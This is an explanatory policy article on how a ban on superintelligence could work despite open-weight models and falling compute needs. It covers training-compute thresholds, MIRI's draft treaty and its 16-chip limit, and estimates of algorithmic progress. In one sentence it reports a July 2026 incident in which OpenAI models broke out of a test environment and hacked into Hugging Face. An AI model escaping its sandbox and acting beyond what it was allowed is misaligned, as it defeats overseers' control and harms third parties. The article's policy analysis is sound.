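# How a ban on superintelligence could deal with open-weight models and algorithmic progress

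## What a ban on superintelligence has to control

A ban on superintelligence is a national law or international agreement that forbids anyone to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. Some proposals include a way to lift the ban later, while others would make it permanent. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom had put forward bills of this kind by September 2026.

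A ban on superintelligence aims to stop the system before it exists, so it has to act on something earlier that an inspector can observe, which is called the ban's trigger. Choosing a trigger is hard because only some of the ingredients of AI are physical. Chips and data centres are bulky and expensive, but trained models and the methods for making them are files and ideas that people can copy easily. Better methods also reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability.

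### How developers make a model, and what they publish

Suppose a company wants a model that can find and fix software bugs. It collects a huge amount of text and code and sets up a network with 70 billion adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. In training, the network receives a passage and predicts the next token (a fragment about the length of a short word). An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of these corrections, the weights determine what the model can do. At two bytes each, they make a 140-gigabyte file, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

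Engineers measure the effort in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for networks of this kind allows six operations per weight per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. If the company trains on 2.4 trillion tokens, its training compute comes to

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^12) ≈ 10^24 FLOP.

A thousand of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would need about a month to perform 10^24 operations (FLOP), if each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The largest models take far more. The *Summary* of a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours a ban, cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with over 10^25 FLOP as of 2025.

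The company then puts the model through post-training. It might have the model attempt thousands of repairs, run the repaired programs, and strengthen whatever led to a working result. This technique is called reinforcement learning. Post-training can use a small fraction of the computing power of the original run or a large share of it.

Running the finished model is called inference. The weights no longer change, and the cost drops to about two operations per weight per token, so a repair a thousand tokens long takes some 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP, roughly a seven-billionth of the training run. This gap explains much of the interest in regulating training. Large training runs are costly, rare and confined to big clusters of chips, whereas a single use of a model is cheap and can happen almost anywhere. (The contrast has limits: a company that lets a model work on one problem for days can spend a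 great deal on inference, and may get better results for it.)

Meanwhile, engineers clean the data, improve the design of the network and write software that makes better use of the chips. As a result, the same capability takes less training compute, which is called algorithmic progress. Its speed can be expressed as an efficiency factor, which is the compute a capability needs now divided by the compute it needs a year later. Suppose, for illustration, that the factor is three. The repair model that took 10^24 FLOP to train would then take 3.3 × 10^23 a year later, 1.1 × 10^23 after two years and 3.7 × 10^22 after three. A rival who still used 10^24 FLOP after three years would get a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 at the start.

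Suppose the company decides to share its work. It could put the weights online, which would make the repair model an open-weight model. Anyone could download it, run it and post-train it further, perhaps into a tool for breaking into computers. Those users would get an ability that the company had already paid to develop, and the company could not recall the copies. Or it could keep the weights private and publish a paper describing its method, including the cleaner data and the better network. Readers would still need chips and a training run of their own, but the method would make that run cheaper, as well as later runs for models that the company never had in mind.

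A limit on training compute deals badly with both open weights and published methods. Downloading weights involves no training, so the limit doesn't apply. Published methods let people legally build more capable models without exceeding the limit.

### Who wants a ban and who opposes one

Support for prohibition grew after a series of incidents in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. In September, Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar then unveiled a bill, which several employees of leading AI companies endorsed, including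 a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to AP's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

The British bill comes from Alex Sobel, a Labour MP. In a letter, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it and seek an international agreement (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. ControlAI, a campaign group, published the letter. Its head, Andrea Miotti, wants governments to act now and not wait for "another warning shot" (Miotti 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). The Future of Life Institute, an older think tank, asks for something more selective. Its president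 called for licensing, liability for companies and executives, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*).

Most company leaders who have voiced alarm want a slower pace, not a ban. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on September 12 asking developers to slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the fears overblown. Dean W. Ball signed a letter in favour of such "pacing". In a post quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he explained that he and most signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. In his essay, which Gibson (2026) reprinted in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown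 in new developments*, Amodei also argued that simply refusing to build the technology would forgo its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank that opposes a ban, argued that China will not stop developing advanced AI because the United States does, so a ban would give China an advantage "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". It added that the benefits of AI are already tangible, while many of the worst dangers are speculative. President Donald Trump rejected all international control of AI in his September address to the United Nations. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reported that he also used the speech to rename artificial intelligence in general "super intelligence". The word therefore does not always refer to what the bills would prohibit when it is used in American politics.

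More than 20 countries, most of them European, urged binding safety measures that month, but Roytburg noted that the United States and China abstained. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's Senate office lists a worldwide ban among the bill's aims. An agreement that included China would largely answer the objection about China, but it would not deal with the weights and methods that private individuals everywhere already have, including in the countries that signed.

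### Four possible triggers

A ban can set a limit on training compute, measured in FLOP. Any training run above this threshold would be forbidden or need permission. A large part of the appeal is that officials can estimate a run's compute before it begins, from the number of chips and the days of training planned.

A ban can instead apply to specific developers. The law names the companies, or defines them by size or spending, and imposes duties on them regardless of what they are building.

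A third possibility is to define the ban by measured capability, so that it covers any model that can do certain things, such as automate AI research, however little it cost to train. The Sanders–Casar bill works largely this way. Someone has to test for these abilities, and the model may already exist by then.

Finally, a ban can cover a type of research, such as work on training methods that sharply reduce the compute a powerful model needs. Casar has floated a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The day before he first posted the idea, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

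Drafters can combine triggers. MIRI's proposed agreement between the United States and China would limit both compute and research, because, MIRI argues, better algorithms and hardware "lower the bar" for training a dangerous model.

### The argument that a ban must erode

MIRI's reason for that pairing is close to the main argument against expecting any ban to last. In full, the argument has four premises:

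1. A fixed limit on training compute permits more capability each year as methods improve.
2. Methods would go on improving under a ban.
3. Weights and methods spread to actors whom the ban does not reach, and nobody can recall them.
4. Governments cannot restrict publication effectively at an acceptable cost.

Therefore the ban fails after some time.

The first premise is mostly arithmetic. Let S be the training compute that superintelligence would take with today's methods, L the legal limit, and g the efficiency factor. After t years the compute needed has fallen to S / g^t, and it reaches the limit when

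t = log(S / L) / log(g).

Nobody knows S, and it may not exist, because superintelligence might require ideas that no amount of compute can replace. Under the formula, how long the limit holds depends on the ratio of S to L and on how fast methods improve. If S is a thousand times L and methods improve threefold a year, the limit holds for a little over six years.

The limit lasts that long only if g stays at three, which is what the second premise concerns. Any estimate of g from recent years comes from a period when rich companies ran enormous numbers of experiments, and a ban would stop many such experiments. If g were 1.2, the same limit would last about 38 years. A regulator could also keep lowering L as methods improve. In principle, the first premise would then no longer apply, because it concerns a fixed limit, but a limit that keeps falling would eventually cover computers in university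 laboratories and then in ordinary businesses.

The third premise covers people who would ignore the limit wherever it was set. Released weights and published methods threaten a ban in different ways. A released model keeps roughly the abilities it had at release, plus whatever its new owners add by post-training, so copying a model well short of superintelligence does not make it superintelligent. How much released models matter depends partly on how far they trail the best closed ones. Published methods accumulate, and each improvement can multiply the effect of the last. An open-weight model good enough to do AI research would combine the two threats, because its owners could use it to find new methods outside any regulator's view.

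The fourth premise rules out the obvious remedy, secrecy rules, and it mixes a factual claim with a value judgement. The history of cryptography and of research on dangerous pathogens offers some evidence on the factual question of whether such rules would slow the spread of ideas. How much restriction on science is acceptable depends on how bad the alternative looks. A reader who agrees with MIRI that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe will tolerate restrictions that ITIF would find absurd.

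These premises threaten some triggers more than others. Falling compute requirements directly undermine a compute threshold. They do not formally affect a capability test, which applies however little compute a model needs, but inspectors can only test a model they know exists. A list of developers becomes obsolete once a developer not on it can do the work, and a restriction on research is worth having only if the fourth premise is false.

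Even if all four premises are true, it follows only that a ban would eventually fail, not that it would achieve nothing. A limit that lasted six years would still provide six years, and MIRI presents its agreement as a way to gain time to strengthen international coordination, protect critical infrastructure and work out how to design superhuman minds safely. ITIF objects that a ban would do harm if it delayed only the countries that obeyed it, because the world might then get the same technology from a less careful builder. That may be right, but it depends on a prediction about what China would do, which is not among the four premises.

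The argument is strongest against proposals for a permanent ban, such as the one Sanders has called for. If the four premises hold, a ban cannot work permanently, though the years of delay might still be useful.

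## Bans keyed to training compute

People who want to ban superintelligence would prefer to forbid dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Developers do plan and budget for training compute in advance, so a ban can limit compute instead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's full draft of a ban, that they would prefer a limit on capability but use compute because it is "an available proxy".

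Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give several more reasons to base limits on training compute. With a given method, less compute generally produces a less capable model, so a developer who trains a smaller model to stay under a limit sacrifices capability. A firm that rents out chips can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. Cost also rises in step with compute. At 2024 rental prices, Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26, so a threshold that high does not affect universities and small firms.

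Large runs also need equipment that is hard to hide. An H100 chip used efficiently can sustain about 10^15 FLOP a second, so finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 11,600 of them. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 1,160, and a run of 10^24 takes about 116. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate a data centre of 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100, so violations would be harder to detect if a government set a lower limit.

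### MIRI's thresholds and the ones already in law

The MIRI draft, from November 2025, sets rules for training runs based on how much compute they use. Anyone may train with up to 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report in advance to a technical body set up by the signatories and provide the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China must approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal unless the body grants an exemption for something it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles or medical technology.

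A separate rule caps further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP. By MIRI's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using the models with public weights, but they think governments can still stop people from heavily modifying them, because that takes a lot of chips.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft sets compute limits and presumes that anyone who exceeds them without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

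MIRI chose 10^24 because it is slightly below the training compute of some models that were near the state of the art in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues expected models trained within the limit to be safe with the algorithms of the time, and wanted to leave some room for the algorithms to improve. They point out that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 forced the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same thresholds and describes its numbers as guesses.

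Compute thresholds in existing law are ten to a hundred times higher, and crossing them has much milder consequences.

| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^22 | Advance approval and monitoring |
| MIRI draft, for existing models | 10^23 of further training | Prohibition |
| MIRI draft | 10^24 | Prohibition |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report incidents |
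| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Duties to disclose safety practices and report incidents |
| US Executive Order 14110 (no longer in force) | 10^26 | Duties to notify the government and share security measures and test results |

Unlike a ban, the EU's threshold lets developers who cross it go ahead if they meet extra duties. This difference affects how the thresholds are likely to move. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. Raising a ban's threshold would legalise training that the signatories had agreed to prevent, whereas raising the EU's would relieve some developers of some duties.

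### What sixteen chips can do

The MIRI draft also limits chips, because a limit on operations would do little if people could own large clusters in private. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Smaller groups can stay where they are, as long as their owners do not link them into something larger or use them for prohibited training.

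How much could someone train on the largest cluster that escapes monitoring? An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but adequate for much of training. If the developer keeps the chips at half their top speed, 16 of them deliver

16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes 7.3 days, a run of 10^23 takes 73 days, and a run of 10^24 takes two years. Scher and colleagues, who calculated the first and last of these times, call the assumptions realistic but optimistic. If each chip sustained only 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as in the earlier bug-repair example, the runs would take 18 days, six months and five years.

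The chip limit therefore supports the ban at 10^24 FLOP much better than it supports the inspections meant to start at 10^22. Someone with a legal, undeclared cluster could pass the reporting threshold in about a week without reporting it. In under three months, they could give an existing open-weight model as much further training as the draft allows anyone. After a year, the cluster would have done 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is fifty times the inspection threshold and half the amount at which the ban starts. The authorities couldn't detect this from the hardware, so they would have to rely on informants and other intelligence.

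MIRI considered this margin tolerable because models trained with about 10^22 FLOP had so far seemed innocuous. That is weaker evidence about models trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the judgement depends on 2025 methods. The margin may also be wider than calculated. A simulation study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), found that a developer could exceed MIRI's threshold, and the higher ones in existing law, by spreading a run over many sites, each too small to need registration.

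The draft forbids such linking, but enforcement would require tracking a great many chips. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped TPUs (Google-designed AI chips) with the capacity of 2 million H100s, enough to fill 125,000 clusters of the largest size that can go undeclared. Under the draft, governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales, on the expectation that few chips will be left over once the larger clusters are registered. The technical body could lower the limit to eight chips, which would double all the times above, but inspectors would then have to look for even smaller clusters.

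### What the count measures badly

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training, a model's first large training run on text, used 90 to 99% of training compute, and more pre-training compute fairly reliably produced a better model. Epoch AI argued in an essay written with Google DeepMind's policy writers that this was no longer a good description. As recently as 2024, Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1%.

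Reinforcement learning is the clearest case of a large gain in capability from little extra training compute. OpenAI's o1 was probably its earlier model GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning and more compute for each answer. Epoch AI guessed that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pre-training. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Spending the same compute on more pre-training would hardly have changed either score. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported a similar pattern at Anthropic. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after pre-training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capability.

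MIRI's draft counts reinforcement learning as training compute, and its separate cap on further training of existing models would rule out some large gains in ability. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to raise a model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, with about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train the base model. That was more than 6 × 10^23 FLOP, over six times the draft's cap. For new models, however, the draft sets a single limit of 10^24 FLOP, which a developer can divide between pre-training and reinforcement learning however produces the most capable model. Two models trained with the same total compute can therefore differ greatly in ability.

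With distillation and synthetic data, it is unclear which operations belong to which model. Suppose a company has a model with 400 billion weights write 1.5 trillion tokens of text, and then trains a model with 30 billion weights on that text. By the rules of thumb from the previous section, the compute is:

- 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train the small model;
- 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to write the text;
- 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to have trained the large model in the first place, if it learned from 15 trillion tokens.

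If only the small model's own training counts, the project is well below MIRI's prohibition threshold. Counting the compute used to generate the text puts it over that threshold, and adding the large model's training puts it over the EU's threshold as well. Epoch AI found that current policies typically leave out the larger model's training. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the American executive order did not. MIRI's draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's weights, which on a plain reading covers only the small model's own training. Inspectors could use the list of permitted techniques to keep synthetic text out of approved runs, but that list does not apply below 10^22 FLOP.

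The uncounted compute can be large. Microsoft spent a quarter of phi-4's pre-training budget on text from a stronger model, though this is an extreme case. Developers also train separate reward models to grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and regulators don't count that compute either. A stricter rule could count all of it, but that would not resolve Epoch AI's deeper objection that nobody knows how much each kind of compute contributes to ability, or how the kinds interact.

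A training-compute threshold also leaves out inference, the compute used to run a model after it has been trained. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing compute thresholds, found that none of them attaches any duty to inference. Yet a finished model can do better when its user runs it with more compute or connects it to tools such as a web browser. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some recent models keep improving with inference compute well past the most they used on any one task in training. An inspector who tested such a model with an ordinary amount of compute could badly underestimate what it can do.

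MIRI's chip limit gives some protection here, since heavy inference also needs many chips and would mostly happen in monitored buildings. But the draft lets people keep running existing models there. Scher and colleagues concede that once someone builds a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures. They cite this as a reason to stop early.

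Some proposals limit how a company uses its computing power, which avoids having to assign compute to particular models. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have auditors verify how each AI company divides its compute, and would cap the share used to improve capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by a year. The cap would apply whether a company spent its allowance on pre-training, reinforcement learning or synthetic data. However, it would depend on what counts as improving capabilities, and companies would have a strong incentive to describe their work as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition will be exact and prefer to err on the side of counting too much. The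 scheme would slow companies that submit to audits, and its proponents present the year's delay as time to set up something more durable.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold used in some laws. These models included some that advanced the frontier, and some took considerably fewer operations than the threshold. The count includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic.

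McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss highly capable models and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

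The disclosure also shows how little outsiders know about training compute. Developers generally keep it secret, and McCandlish said that most outside estimates for Claude had been too high. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from prices and hardware, told backslashN that he had put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26, and he revised his figures downwards. A government that relied on such estimates would have thought its threshold covered models that were actually below it. Heim and Koessler are probably right that outsiders can verify compute, but only outsiders who can inspect the chips or their operators' records.

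The implications for international agreements are less clear. backslashN called the news "really bad" for most proposals that rely on verifying compute. One of them, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms, assuming that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If powerful models take less compute than the planners assumed, unwatched clusters become dangerous sooner. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He also noted that Anthropic had said "most" models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26.

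A training run of 10^26 FLOP is still far beyond a small undeclared cluster, and would take 200 years on MIRI's 16 chips. A medium-sized hidden site is the greater concern. A developer in a hurry would need more than 10,000 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP, and MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably find a site that large. Reaching 10^25 would take a little over 1,000, and MIRI is unsure whether they could find a site of that size. Anthropic has not published how far below 10^26 its most efficient models fell, so it is hard to say how close training a leading model now is to a scale that a government could hide.

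### Whether a filter can carry a prohibition

Training compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with what it can do, which correlates with the harm it might cause. None of these correlations is tight, so a threshold misses some capable models. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend compute as an "initial filter". The threshold picks out models that deserve a closer look, and tests of those models determine what the developer has to do. Similarly, American environmental regulators assess the risk from a contaminant more fully once it reaches a certain concentration.

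Mistakes matter less when a compute threshold is used to select models for extra scrutiny than when it is used to ban them. If a harmless model crosses a threshold for scrutiny, its developer spends some time and money on tests, which then show that the model is harmless. A dangerous model below the threshold escapes the extra scrutiny, but other laws still apply to it. Under a ban, if a harmless model would cross the threshold, the public loses a useful model, and no test can correct the mistake because nobody is allowed to train it. A dangerous model below the threshold could cause the disaster that the ban was meant to prevent.

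Heim and Koessler accordingly advise regulators to attach lighter duties to cruder measures and to set higher thresholds for stricter duties. MIRI's draft instead attaches a prohibition to a crude measure and sets the threshold at a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth of California's. They disagree mainly about what is at stake. Heim and Koessler want to avoid burdening firms whose models pose little risk, while Scher and colleagues believe that a single failure could kill everyone and are willing to give up many harmless models to avoid one.

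If they are right about the danger, a low threshold is a reasonable choice. It only has to stay well below the point where the danger begins, wherever that is, so it does not need to separate dangerous models from safe ones. The draft also keeps some of the advantages of a filter, because inspectors look at individual runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and the exemptions allow a second look at runs above that. The drawback is that most of the models the threshold stops would have done no harm.

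The thresholds in existing law are too high to serve the same purpose. A ban on training above 10^26 FLOP would have allowed most of the Claude models of 2026. A ban above 10^25 would have stopped more of them, but it would still have allowed DeepSeek-V3 and the other models that MIRI used as its benchmark for getting too close to superintelligence. Even the 10^24 limit was based on the algorithms of mid-2025, which have improved since.

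## How better algorithms lower the compute needed

How quickly a compute limit loses its force depends on the efficiency factor g. By the formula from the first section, a capability that takes C₀ FLOP today comes down to a threshold L after

t = ln(C₀ / L) / ln(g) years.

Nobody knows C₀ for superintelligence, but the calculation is more definite for existing models. One example is a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train, the threshold in California's SB 53. If g is 3, developers could match it within MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP after about 4.2 years, and with 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's inspections begin, after about 8.4 years. If g is 6, the times fall to about 2.6 and 5.1 years.

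MIRI's draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s undeclared, and that many can do about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. The compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall to that amount in 4.8 years if it shrinks by a factor of 3 each year, or in 3 years if it shrinks by a factor of 6. The training would then take another year.

Drafters can gain time by setting a lower compute threshold. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of g each year, each tenfold cut in the threshold adds ln(10) / ln(g) years, which is 2.1 years if g is 3 and 1.3 years if g is 6. A drafter who assumes 3 when the true figure is 6 will overestimate the time gained by about 60%, however large the cut.

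### How researchers estimate the factor

Outsiders have to infer g from published models. Newer models tend to use both better methods and more compute, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from each.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the standard historical estimate from 231 models dating from 2012 to 2023. They started with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its number of weights, N, and the number of tokens it learned from, D:

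error = A / N^α + B / D^β.

The other letters are constants fitted to the data. They represented better methods by letting each weight and each token count for more every year, as if networks and datasets were growing without using more compute. The growth rate that best matched the 231 models implied that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That makes g about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

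Because compute budgets grew as methods improved, some of the gain that the equation attributes to better methods may have come from extra compute. Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could cut the estimated total gain over the period about tenfold. The estimate also measures only how well models predict text after pre-training, so it excludes gains from post-training.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured broader abilities. Models soon reach near-perfect scores on most tests, so no single test can track progress for long. The team combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale of capability. They then needed to know how much capability extra compute provides when the methods stay the same. For this they used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta trained several sizes within each generation by the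 same recipe. A model's capability came out as

capability = 0.168 × ln(compute) + b,

where b represents the quality of the methods. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Offsetting a rise of that size takes a cut in compute by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), so g is about 6.

The figure of 0.168 is an average, and the result is very sensitive to it. The first two LLaMA generations imply that g is 5 and 4, while LLaMA 3.1 implies 20. Including statistical error, the range is from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. The team was suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. They got a central estimate of 9 when they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models. That may be the better guide for a ban, since a developer trying to stay below a threshold would choose the most efficient methods available.

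The highest estimate comes from MIRI, the group that drafted the treaty. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with the least compute so far. With post-training included, it estimated g at between 16 and 60. Critics on LessWrong objected that a few outliers such as Grok 3 could be driving the result, and that the paper left out proprietary models whose compute nobody can estimate well. The author replied that the missing models probably made the estimate too low, and that progress was also fast at capability levels without the outliers.

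Catch-up progress concerns abilities that somebody already has. Developers who are catching up know the goal is achievable and can often train on a stronger model's outputs. (Ho and Denain's team excluded models trained this way, called distilled models, partly because their training compute doesn't include the compute used to create the stronger model.) Nobody could copy the first superintelligence from an earlier one, so MIRI's figures are more relevant to how soon people could reproduce today's leading models with little compute than to how soon they could build superintelligence.

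*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other figures close to the 2024 estimate: a 2025 guess from Amodei of a factor of about 4 a year, and an estimate of about 3 based on the prices of open models. These figures support the 2024 estimate less than they seem to, because an estimate from prices and a study of text prediction measure different things. Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and the 2025 papers, wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that almost all the evidence points to the compute needed falling by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. He also called the existing estimates "incredibly uncertain".

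### Sudden jumps and OpenAI's loss record

Progress is also less even than an average suggests. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, dates from 2017. Ho and Besiroglu's team estimated that it alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress, with a plausible range of 3.3 to 45.7. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought another jump. One estimate equates their advantage to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though they require much more inference. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

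Suppose a government expects developers to take 4.2 years to match a 10^26 FLOP model with 10^24 FLOP. If someone finds a tenfold efficiency improvement in the first month, that time shortens by about 2.1 years, even if progress then returns to its old average rate.

OpenAI may have had such a jump in 2026. In November its chief scientist published a record of the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any post-training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the results and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about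 seven times as fast.

This does not mean that g rose sevenfold, because loss also falls when a company trains with more compute, and loss alone doesn't show how much of the fall came from better methods. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, gw (2026) offered an explanation that needs no change in the pace of research. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of improvements at once and use computing power that had been unused. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to be more convincing.

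The measurements are also open to doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits its test sample was small, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz thinks that unlikely.

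The loss curve also understates progress before 2026. Mowshowitz's reading is that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from post-training and reasoning. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Like the Claude Sonnet models described earlier, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but different capability scores, 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). The compute needed for a given capability was therefore falling even while the loss curve was almost flat, so the break in the curve exaggerates how much overall progress sped up.

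METR's analysis is still a reason not to set a compute threshold and leave it unchanged. If gw is right, OpenAI had accumulated improvements that outsiders could not see until it released models that used them. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects that AI could help produce another burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027.

### Gains that need large training runs

The formula so far assumes that g is the same for a company with a giant data centre and for someone with sixteen chips, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small networks with and without the main improvements of the past decade, and measured how much more compute the older versions needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two each. Multiplying the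 separate savings gave a factor of 21.7, but a network with all the improvements needed only 7.9 times less compute, so their benefits partly overlapped. Even with allowances for better data and other changes that the team did not test, the total stayed below a factor of 100, compared with the 22,000 implied by the 2024 estimate.

Much of the difference seems to come from the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, the design it replaced, to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and got a factor of 352 for an early transformer. A better rule for dividing compute between more weights and more text added a further factor of 3.7 at that scale. With smaller improvements included,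 the total gain was a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 a year. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the whole decade may have been a factor of only 20, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period.

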